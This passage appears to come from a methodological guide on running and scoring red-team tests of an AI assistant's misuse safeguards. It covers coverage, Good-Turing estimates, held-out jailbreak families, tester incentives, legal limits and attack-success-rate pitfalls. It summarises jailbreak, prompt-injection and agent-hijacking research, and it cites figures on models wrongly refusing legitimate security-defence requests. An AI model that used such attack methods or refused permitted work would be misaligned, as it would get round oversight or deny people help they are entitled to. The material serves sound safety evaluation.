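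Pairwise coverage will miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a particular attack family used in Hindi through the agent. It is a sensible minimum for low-weight cells but too weak for the most important ones.

The cell-by-cell figures may be too pessimistic, because results in different cells are related. If persuasion fails 34 times in the English chat window, it will probably fail often through the programming interface too, as long as both use the same model and filters. A developer may rely on such similarities if it can explain them and has tested a few, but it should not assume them, because two speed settings of one product responded differently to the same request.

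The 30 long campaigns add a different kind of depth, because a skilled tester changes families and surfaces in response to the assistant and may pass through a dozen cells in a day. The log should list those cells. Each campaign still counts as one trial, so the developer should list campaigns separately from standalone attempts in the table.

### Variety among the attacks

Two attempts in the same cell may be almost identical or share nothing but the label, so researchers also measure variety directly. They usually use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average distance between the embeddings of all the attack prompts measures how varied they are. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related novelty score, the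 distance between new attacks and those already in the starting examples and public benchmarks. It also reports a coverage score, which counts how many of six threat categories the run activated, so a tool could get full marks with one hit in each category.

Near-copies of the same prompt make a test look larger than it is. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 2,304 attempts came in groups of 25 paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4, and the sweep would provide roughly as much information as 680 unrelated attempts.

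Automated attackers are especially prone to repetition. Rewarding a program only for successful attacks encourages it to repeat what worked. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, collects several cases. One tool drew about 80% of the examples it used to build new attacks from two of seven strategies. Another tended to settle on a single pattern. OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, narrowed to a small class of strategies when trained against a single defender.

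Developers respond by rewarding novelty as well as success, but the result depends on how they define novelty. An attacker rewarded for distance between embeddings can score well by changing the topic or wording while reusing the same trick. Embedding distance also misses some real novelty, because two prompts that look alike sometimes exploit different weaknesses. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind rewards its red-teamer for fundamentally different manipulation techniques, not for new wordings. That is a better target, although someone has to decide when two techniques are fundamentally different.

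Distance measures cannot detect a dimension that is missing from the whole test set. For example, a set of English text prompts may be very varied and contain nothing about images. Variety also has no value if the attacks have no chance of working, since a program can produce endless new requests that any model would refuse. An assessor should ask for the share of successful attacks that came from the two most productive techniques, which is easier to interpret than an average distance and harder to inflate with new wordings. *AutoPI* recommends that evaluations report coverage alongside the attack success rate.

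### Discovery curves and the Good-Turing estimate

Coverage tables and variety measures describe what testers tried, and the developer can add a discovery curve to show whether they are still finding new types of failure. The curve plots the number of distinct types found against the number of attempts or hours of work. It usually climbs steeply at first, because common failures turn up quickly, then flattens as testers meet the same ones again.

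*AutoRedClaw* (2026) plots a similar curve for an automated tool that attacks AI agents. Within its first 500 successful attacks, the tool had covered all 9 risk categories and all 12 attack strategies. Of the 108 combinations of the two, it had covered more than 95 in one of its two attack modes but just over 65 in the other. Coverage of combinations was still growing, although the search would have looked complete to someone who checked only the categories and strategies.

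A flat curve may mean that few failures remain, or that the testers have run out of ideas. The developer can find out which by bringing in a new tester or a different tool. If the curve starts climbing again, the earlier plateau reflected the limits of the first team.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the approximate chance that the next finding will be of a new type. It equals *s*/*n*, where *n* is the number of findings so far and *s* is the number that belong to types seen exactly once. If the fictional developer's sweep produces 40 findings, and 12 are of types seen once, the next finding has roughly a 12/40, or 30%, chance of being of a new type. Testers nearly missed the types they saw only once, so if there are many such types, they probably missed others.

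The 30% is the chance that the next finding, not the next attempt, will be of a new type. At a rate of 40 findings in 2,304 attempts, testers would find a new type about once in every 190 further attempts of the same kind.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied a statistical method from ecology to software testing. Ecologists who trap insects use the rare species in their sample to estimate how many species they have missed. Böhme treated program behaviors as species and applied the same statistics to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Testers could then estimate how complete a search was and what more effort would yield, whereas before they had decided when to stop mostly by experience and guesswork.

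The estimate is imprecise for a small number of findings. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error can be as high as about 0.61/*n*. With 40 findings, this corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points in the worst case. A firm guarantee is much harder to get. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem under which, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

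1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*).

With 40 findings, the theorem's error bound at 95% confidence is 83 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. The developer would need about 2,600 findings to reduce the bound to 10 points. The real error will usually be much smaller, because the theorem has to hold for every possible distribution of failures, but the developer cannot know that from the formula.

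In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend the estimate for deciding when to release software and describe it as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of the simulated samples, so a developer that treats an estimate of 30% as a ceiling will often be wrong.

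Record-keeping can also distort the estimate. Many teams delete duplicate reports, which leaves each type with a single entry and pushes the estimate to 100%. If an engineer instead merges the 12 types seen once into three broader types with four findings each, the estimate drops to zero without any further testing. The developer should keep the duplicates and define what makes two findings the same type before counting.

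More fundamentally, the mathematics assumes independent random draws from one fixed population, and adversaries do not draw at random. A tester who finds a weakness returns to it and tells colleagues, which multiplies the repeats and makes the search look more complete than it is. If the developer pays only for new types, testers stop reporting familiar ones, and the search looks less complete. Each fix also changes the population. Even a perfect estimate would describe only what this team would find next if it continued in the same way. A real attacker may have different skills and deliberately look where the team did not. A rare bypass can also quickly become common once somebody posts it online.

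Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly distinguish a fuzzer's findings, which reflect the machine's own randomness, from users' reports, which reflect how people use the software. Their interpretation of the estimate holds only when the reports come from genuine users, so it suits an accidental fault in a banking app much better than deliberate misuse.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate can still be useful when sampling isn't random. Böhme tested it on AFL, a fuzzer that adapts its inputs to earlier results, over 8.2 months of running time on six programs, and the bias shrank as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging for a large automated sweep but less relevant to a few dozen findings by people who talk to one another. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking such estimators by changing the unit of sampling.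 The fictional developer could calculate the estimate from individual findings and again from whole campaigns. If the two results differ widely, it should trust neither. A high estimate is a good reason to continue testing, but a low one is only a weak reason to stop.

### Test prompts and real use

A developer might hope to settle the question of coverage by comparing its test prompts with what people actually send. Kaur tried this with two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, and 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways. One, TF-IDF, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to unusual ones. The other compares embeddings of whole sentences. Higher numbers mean greater similarity:

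| Comparison | By words (TF-IDF) | By sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Test prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to real queries. By other distance measures, the two test sets were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that the sets sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. The measurements support "narrow" better than "redundant", since sets that far apart can hardly be near-copies.

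A developer that sees no harmful answers to AdvBench prompts cannot infer how often ordinary users will receive one, because ordinary users ask different things. Results on one set of prompts can only be used to estimate the failure rate on another if the developer has a reason to think the two are connected.

The test sets' difference from the LMSYS queries does not show that they are far from real attacks, because those queries come mostly from people who are not trying to misuse a chatbot. A good set of attack prompts should look different from requests for recipes and help with homework. AdvBench could be far from ordinary use and still be very close to what criminals send, or it could be far from both. Kaur acknowledges this limit and knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could resolve it. Kaur would prioritize building one over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

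Companies that already have products on the market have some of this traffic in their logs. The fictional developer could compare its test prompts with conversations from accounts it has banned. That sample would have its own bias, because it would include only conversations from attackers the developer caught.

### Held-out attack families

Nobody can list all future attacks, so the developer also needs to know how well the safeguards work against attacks their designers did not anticipate. It can test this by holding back entire families of attacks. Of the eight families in the example, engineers would use the findings from six to improve the filters and the refusal training. Nobody who works on the safeguards would see anything from the other two. Testers would attack with all eight families before and after the changes.

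Suppose the success rate falls from 15% to 1% for the six known attack families, but only from 15% to 12% for the two held-out families. The safeguards have then mostly learned to recognize the examples. If the held-out rate had fallen to 2%, the developer would have some evidence of a more general improvement. Kaur calls the first kind of result behavioral safety, meaning refusal of particular formulations, and the second structural safety. Kaur wants developers to report the gap between known and novel attacks.

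The developer has to hold back complete families of related prompts. If it set aside a random fifth of all prompts, most of them would closely resemble prompts the engineers had seen, and the test would largely measure memorization.

Research gives good reason to expect models to resist familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones. *AutoPI* cites work on jailbreaks in which training on attacks protected models least against attacks that differed from the training examples. Other work found that, for a fixed amount of training, models resisted unseen attacks better when the examples covered a wider range of skills. In one study that Srivastava and colleagues review, the performance of protective filters also varied drastically with the style of jailbreak, and simple methods sometimes matched or beat the most advanced detectors on unfamiliar attacks.

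A small gap is only partly reassuring. SecAlign, a defense against prompt injection, was trained on two simple types of attack, and its developers reported that it also resisted stronger types that were not in its training. Attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign, by adapting their methods to it. Prompts written in advance do not change in response to a defense, so at least some held-out testing should involve people who can study the safeguards and change their approach.

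It is also hard to be sure that a jailbreak family is new to a model. Descriptions of published jailbreaks may be in its training data, and two families with different names may exploit the same weakness. Unpublished methods that outside testers invented are safer choices. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep held-out collections under controlled access. Each collection becomes less useful with use, because once engineers have seen the results and fixed the faults, the developer needs a new family to test the next version.

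## Choosing the testers, their access and their incentives

Thirty failed campaigns against the fictional assistant are evidence about a novice attacker only if the testers were at least as capable as the novice and tried at least as hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this into conditions that an assessor can check. The developer in its example has to show that individual testers are better on average than individual novices at getting past safeguards, have comparable resources and have good reason to want to succeed. The novice in the example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

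The example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that a team meeting these conditions would find what real attackers find. Comparing averages may also be too lenient. Thousands of people may try to break a popular product, either to misuse it or because they enjoy it, and one unusually able person can post a working method for the rest. Clymer and colleagues respond by continuing the tests after release and letting testers use any jailbreaks they find online.

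### Matching the testers to the feared misuser

The fictional developer could apply the conditions like this:

| | The feared novice | The testers |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with jailbreaks | Can copy published methods | Have broken comparable products before |
| Knowledge of cyberattacks | None | None needed; experts judge the answers |
| Time | 200 hours | 40 hours per campaign, plus two extra campaigns of 200 hours to check that 40 is enough |
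| Money | $2,000 | $2,000 per campaign for tools and other AI models |
| Accounts | Five | Five |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Anything published | Anything the novice could learn, and more |
| Motive | Wants the attack to work | A bonus for each confirmed success, and no shares in the developer |

Skill with jailbreaks and knowledge of the harmful subject are separate qualifications. A professional hacker may notice that the assistant's answer is wrong and steer it toward a right one, which a novice could not do. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. The most realistic is to hide the correct answers from testers and penalize each wrong submission, because a real novice who followed bad advice would lose time. The most cautious is to give testers the correct answers, so they can see where the model went wrong, but forbid them to give it those answers. Their example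 safety case takes a middle course, in which testers do not know the answers but may submit an attempt every five minutes without penalty.

Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as the novice could learn. If the developer plans to publish a description of its filters at launch, testers need that description beforehand. Knowing more than that makes the test stricter and saves time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems benefited from in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. But a novice may not be able to find a bypass that depends on inside information. The developer can check by asking a second tester with only public information to achieve the same result.

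Banning testers' accounts makes them spend their hours opening new ones instead of looking for weaknesses, but exempting testers from bans leaves a safeguard out of the test. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their results. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that the team cannot use. The fictional novice has five accounts, so each notional ban would use up one. A success after the fifth ban would not breach the requirement, but the developer should still record it, since a slightly richer novice could have opened a sixth account.

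### Paying for success

Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for results that raise the estimated risk. They would also run a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to report faults and pays them only for success. Contractors should not own shares in the developer, because they would then profit from a release that their own findings could delay. Their example developer also drops contractors who perform much worse than the others, to prevent boredom. Clymer and colleagues want a diverse team that explores many strategies, but this rule could discourage exploration, because testers who worry about their next contract have a reason to stick to methods that already work.

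The details of a prize scheme also affect what testers try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with prizes from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge and deducted points for length. These rules encouraged competitors to keep improving their attacks, but partly by making them shorter, and length matters little to a criminal. A misuse exercise should base rewards on the seriousness of the help that testers obtain from the model.

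Skilled testers are expensive. For their study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed exercises that paid testers between $38 for a short session and $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. At the expert rate of $200 an hour, the fictional developer's 1,200 hours of campaigns would cost $240,000 before bonuses.

### Comparing types of tester

**In-house teams** can start before release, read the logs and test the ordinary software around the model. Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. But staff may share their colleagues' assumptions. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had dismissed two vulnerabilities in its systems as "useless" to an attacker, but researchers then found a way to exploit them during the company's work with NIST. The exploit could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems that OpenAI's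 agent could reach in a session. This single case doesn't show how often in-house teams miss things, and it involved hijacking an agent rather than misuse by its own user.

Microsoft now thinks that no internal team can supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that red-teaming requires. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announces a network of outside specialists and gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, but reports no results yet.

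**Hired specialists** can bring skill and persistence, but each has a limited repertoire. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran gives some idea of how much this matters. More than 500 people took part. The task was prompt injection rather than misuse by a user, but the researchers could compare people with an automated attacker on the same 29 scenarios:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios in which the attack succeeded |
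|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

Even the best of these three individuals failed in a quarter of the scenarios that the crowd solved, so relying on one star tester is risky, and several specialists with different methods are a better choice. The comparison between the crowd and the automated search is less fair, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario, while the search had one run at each. Nasr and colleagues think repeated runs would have improved its results considerably. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

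**Public competitions** are useful because they attract many and varied testers. Many entrants have little skill or submit the same attack repeatedly, so a contest's average success rate is a poor guide to what a capable attacker could do. A company also cannot safely ask hundreds of strangers to extract working attack plans, so it may have to use harmless substitutes. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which drew on interviews with practitioners and observation of three public events, found that the events helped to educate the public but only let people test systems that companies had already built. This restriction matters less for misuse, because attackers also work with the finished product.

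**Government institutes** can bring knowledge that a company could not easily hire. Anthropic says that staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, red-teamed its Claude models for a year in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic also gave American and British government testers access to its models at several stages of development.

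That access was voluntary, and developers can withhold it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release in September 2026. Testers who receive a model after release can still find faults, but the developer can no longer fix them before launch.

**Automated attackers** are best at broad, repetitive testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft moved from fully manual testing to testing supported by PyRIT, Microsoft's free software for generating prompts, running attacks and scoring the responses. Repeating an attack many times also helps testers estimate how often it works, since a model may answer the same request differently each time. The team still relies on people to decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole products and define new kinds of harm. It found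 AI judges good enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where it called in experts.

People also have to judge what a response means in another culture. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Microsoft model whose safety training was only in English and found that its refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They caution that less widely used languages need further study.

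The automated search tried many approaches in the contest scenarios, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. That was in 2025, and automated attackers improve as their underlying models do. When Feffer and colleagues replaced a small attacking model with a leading commercial one, success rates rose overall. An assessor should therefore ask which model wrote the attacks and whether it ever refused to, as the small model did when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode.

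For the fictional assistant, an automated attacker could make the 2,304 short attempts, and 15 hired specialists could run two campaigns each. Some of the specialists should be native speakers of the languages in the coverage table. In-house staff would supply tools and logs but would not run any of the 30 campaigns, because most of them own company shares. A bug bounty could then bring in people with methods that the specialists lack.

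### Writing the brief

Good testers may still overlook a harm if their instructions focus on something else. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 cases, including 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. The instructions in these cases differ along 13 dimensions, including length, examples, definitions of harm, time limits and pay. One set of instructions only asked people to make the AI "behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into categories. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Instructions for people often set boundaries, such as a ban on destructive actions, whereas those for automated attackers often tell them to ignore ethical limits.

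To produce the study's 22,500 automated attacks, the researchers adapted five real briefs to three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A separate AI model judged the responses. After the researchers removed technical failures, 20,812 results remained:

| Feature of the brief | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower type of harm | 16.1% |
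| Names a narrower type and a specific example of it | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples for the attacker to follow | 21.7% |
| Has no such examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| Does not define the harm | 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed briefs depended on the type of harm. Between the broadest and the most specific briefs, the success rate rose from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm, but fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for loss of personal autonomy. One well-protected model refused much more often when a request named a severe physical harm than when the request was broad.

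The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so those comparisons are experiments. Examples and definitions came with the five original briefs, so some other feature of those briefs could explain any differences linked to them. The main patterns appeared again with a leading commercial model as attacker and as target, but no human testers took part.

The study is a reason to try more than one brief with a human team. The fictional developer could give half its specialists a broad brief about serious cyberattacks and the other half a specific brief for each goal, then compare what they find. Worked examples seem worth including, but they should come from several attack families so that testers do not all copy the same one. The lower success rate for briefs with definitions is a weak reason to omit the success criterion, because Feffer and colleagues suggest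 that a formal definition may trigger refusals in AI models, which is not a problem for people reading a brief. The developer should keep the exact wording of every brief with the results.

### Legal limits on testing

Terms of service may prohibit the attempts at misuse that red-teaming requires. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no reply and left those models out. The terms of some openly downloadable models also prohibited such tests. A developer that commissions an exercise can solve this problem by authorizing it in writing. The authorization should name the testers, accounts, products and permitted methods, and commit the developer not to ban or sue anyone who stays within its limits.

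Independent researchers have less protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who gets a chatbot to write harmful text. It also does not prevent a company from closing the researcher's account or suing.

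Testers can break the law even when they have the developer's permission. Images of child sexual abuse are the hardest case, because a tester may commit an offense by showing that a model can produce one. DIGIT explained in 2025 that criminal liability prevented developers in Britain from testing their models for this. The government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to let "authorised testers" do this testing. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reported that the amendment would apply to the technology industry and child protection charities.

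The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on April 29, 2026. The government's factsheet on the Act (2026) describes a new offense aimed at AI models optimized to create such images. Royal Assent alone does not authorize any company to test, so a British developer must first confirm that the testing provision is in force and covers its staff and contractors.

In the United States, section 2252A of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. A safety purpose may not protect testers, so a US developer needs specialist legal advice before any test that could produce such an image. Lawyers might approve a narrower test in which the image generator is disconnected and testers check only whether the input filter blocks requests for such images.

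### Protecting the testers

Even legal material can harm the people who read or watch it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red-teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content, and want teams to have mental health support and ways to step back. Automation moves some of this burden to reviewers. When Feffer and colleagues checked the output of their automated attacks, they read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. A developer should therefore extend the same support to judges and to engineers who study the transcripts.

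Paying for results can undermine these protections. Testers paid only when they succeed lose income whenever they take a break, and those who fear being dropped may not admit they need one. The developer should keep paying the flat wage during breaks and let testers refuse a subject without penalty. Bounty participants receive no wage, so the developer should warn them about the material before they start and leave the most disturbing subjects to hired teams.

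## Scoring responses and comparing attack success rates

The fictional developer finishes testing with transcripts of 30 long campaigns and 2,304 short attempts. A judge has to score the responses before anyone can tell how often the safeguards failed.

### Scoring one response

A judge can ask whether the model answered or refused, whether the answer is accurate and useful to an attacker, and how severe the harm would be if someone acted on it. Four invented responses to the novice show how far these scores can diverge:

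| The assistant's response | Answered? | Useful and accurate? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and suggests a course in network security | No | – | None |
| Explains how ransomware gangs choose their victims | Yes | Accurate, but newspapers have printed it | None added |
| Gives a confident plan that fails on the practice network | Yes | No | Little |
| Gets the novice past a stage where other novices were stuck | Yes | Yes | Severe |

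A program that checks only for refusals would count three successes, although only the last response meets the developer's criterion. The developer should still record the failed plan, because the safeguards let it through and only the model's mistake made it harmless. A more capable model behind the same safeguards might not make that mistake. The developer should therefore log whether the safeguards failed separately from whether the answer would have helped.

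Published scales differ on whether unreliable output should score lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of AI judges, had people rate responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A 3 meant some relevant information with significant caveats or gaps, and the study counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. The raters assessed the model's willingness to help, so code that would not run could still score 5. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives unreliable output a lower score because an attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. A willingness scale is fine for testing refusal training, but the fictional developer needs something closer to Anthropic's approach.

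Anthropic's scale rates a whole jailbreak rather than one response. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it.

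The rating also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw, in December 2021, when no other tool can find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Companies are still working on a common scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system like the one security professionals use for software flaws, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

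Programs can do part of the scoring by running the assistant's code on an isolated network and recording what happens, but they are much worse at determining whether a novice would have been stuck without that code. The fictional developer's two experts make that judgment without knowing which version of the assistant produced each response.

### Scoring the request and the response separately

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the scoring scheme at Scale, a company that sells red-teaming to AI labs, businesses and public bodies. Scale's graders first score what the user asked for, using only the prompt. If they read the response first, the same prompt could look innocent or malicious depending on whether the answer was harmless or dangerous.

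Graders then score the response by what the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user who receives working code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code. Attackers often split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so graders score the conversation as a whole. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a hired security tester.

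The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. The more harmful the request, the less help it takes for the model to fail. For example, supplying a working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

For the fictional assistant, the response score matters more, because the scanner works equally well whatever the user said about it, and a careful attacker would not mention a target. The request score is more useful for deciding whether a refusal was a mistake. An assessor should ask for both scores, since the combined rating does not show which one made a finding serious.

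In September 2026 Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading lab stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

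Each prompt was a single message, so the test did not cover tasks split across several messages. The percentages come from yes-or-no verdicts, which do not distinguish critical findings from medium-severity ones. Scale profits when developers worry about misuse, so it would be valuable for someone without that interest to repeat the test.

### Scoring over-refusal

Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Its red team writes four prompts on the same topic with different levels of risk, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that is equally cautious about all four is reacting to the topic rather than the risk.

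Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), also at Scale, measured the problem in *Defensive Refusal Bias* using 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from authorized defenders, so the researchers counted every refusal as an error. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with individual rates of 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6%.

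The refusals were concentrated in important tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which users stated that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of those without such a statement. Rewording those requests to remove the statement lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%.

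The models date from 2024, so current products may score quite differently. A program identified refusals by matching phrases, and it counted vague guidance as a refusal. Still, a single average can hide a task for which the product is almost useless. The fictional developer allows the assistant to refuse up to 5% of legitimate security requests. It would do better to also set a limit for each type of task.

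Scoring a refusal also requires deciding which requests are legitimate. Campbell and colleagues want models to work out what the user intends. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead bases the decision on the technical content of the request. Under that policy, a refusal may be correct even when the user is an honest defender, so developers with different policies could score the same refusal differently.

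Some publishers combine both kinds of failure in one number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Very different models can get similar scores on such an index. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86, the same as a model that achieved 86% on both. An assessor therefore needs the two percentages as well as the index.

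### One try against the best of many

The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that the judge counts as achieved within a stated number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because it sounds like the share of *attacks* that succeed. Testers may attack one goal hundreds of times and count it as achieved if a single attack works.

If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

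1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

With a 1% chance per try, this comes to 98% over 392 tries.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method achieved 89% of goals on Meta's Llama 2, whereas an established method achieved 31%. For their own method, they collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring program to select the most promising one, and counted the goal as achieved if the judge accepted that response. For the established method, they collected only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other. The new method may still be better, but the two percentages are not enough to show that.

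Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in the large comparison by Chu and colleagues, whose prompts they had audited. That study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per goal but sent the unaltered prompts only once. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the unaltered prompts succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each one 50 times, with the model set to give varied responses, the rate rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

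The rerun used a different judge, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the prompts were also not clearly harmful, so 83% does not measure how dangerous the model was. Llama 2 is several generations out of date, but the lesson about method still applies to current models. Anyone who claims a jailbreak works should first show that it beats asking the plain question the same number of times.

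The attack success rate for single tries does not determine the rate after many. Suppose attacks on two systems each succeed on 20% of single tries. In the first system, attacks always succeed for a fifth of the goals and never for the rest, so the rate is still 20% after 50 tries. In the second, every goal has a 20% chance on each try, so practically all of them have succeeded at least once after 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. Across most settings of the Llama 2 models, the one-try rate stayed near 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the responses became more varied.

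The threat model should determine the number of tries. A real attacker can usually ask again, so a one-try rate understates the risk for most misuse. A best-of-392 rate may overstate it for the fictional assistant, because the novice has only five accounts and the developer may ban them all long before the 392nd request. The novice also has to recognize the one good answer among hundreds of bad ones. The developer could report the rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries, so readers can choose the figure that best fits the attacker they have in mind.

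### How judge errors distort the rate

Even with the number of tries settled, the measured rate depends on the judge's mistakes. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If α is the true success rate and each goal gets one try, the expected result is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

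Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can receive different scores. In their example, half of the attacks on each system really succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It makes different kinds of mistakes, though:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
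| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Measured rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

A reader who saw only the measured rates would think System A was safer. Using the same judge for both systems does not prevent this mistake, even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

The example is invented, but researchers have met the problem in practice. One team noticed that two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful help. The choice of judge also reversed a ranking in the team's results. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

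False positives inflate the measured attack success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose the assistant gives harmful help in 1% of 10,000 responses, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.03. The judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful responses and 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and about three in four flagged responses are false alarms.

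Repeated attempts make a judge's errors matter more. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 78% of the time. A best-of-50 test could then show an attack success rate of 78% for a system that never gave harmful help. Mistakes about the same request tend to repeat, so the real effect is probably smaller, but a person should still confirm any success in a best-of-many test.

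### How reliable current judges are

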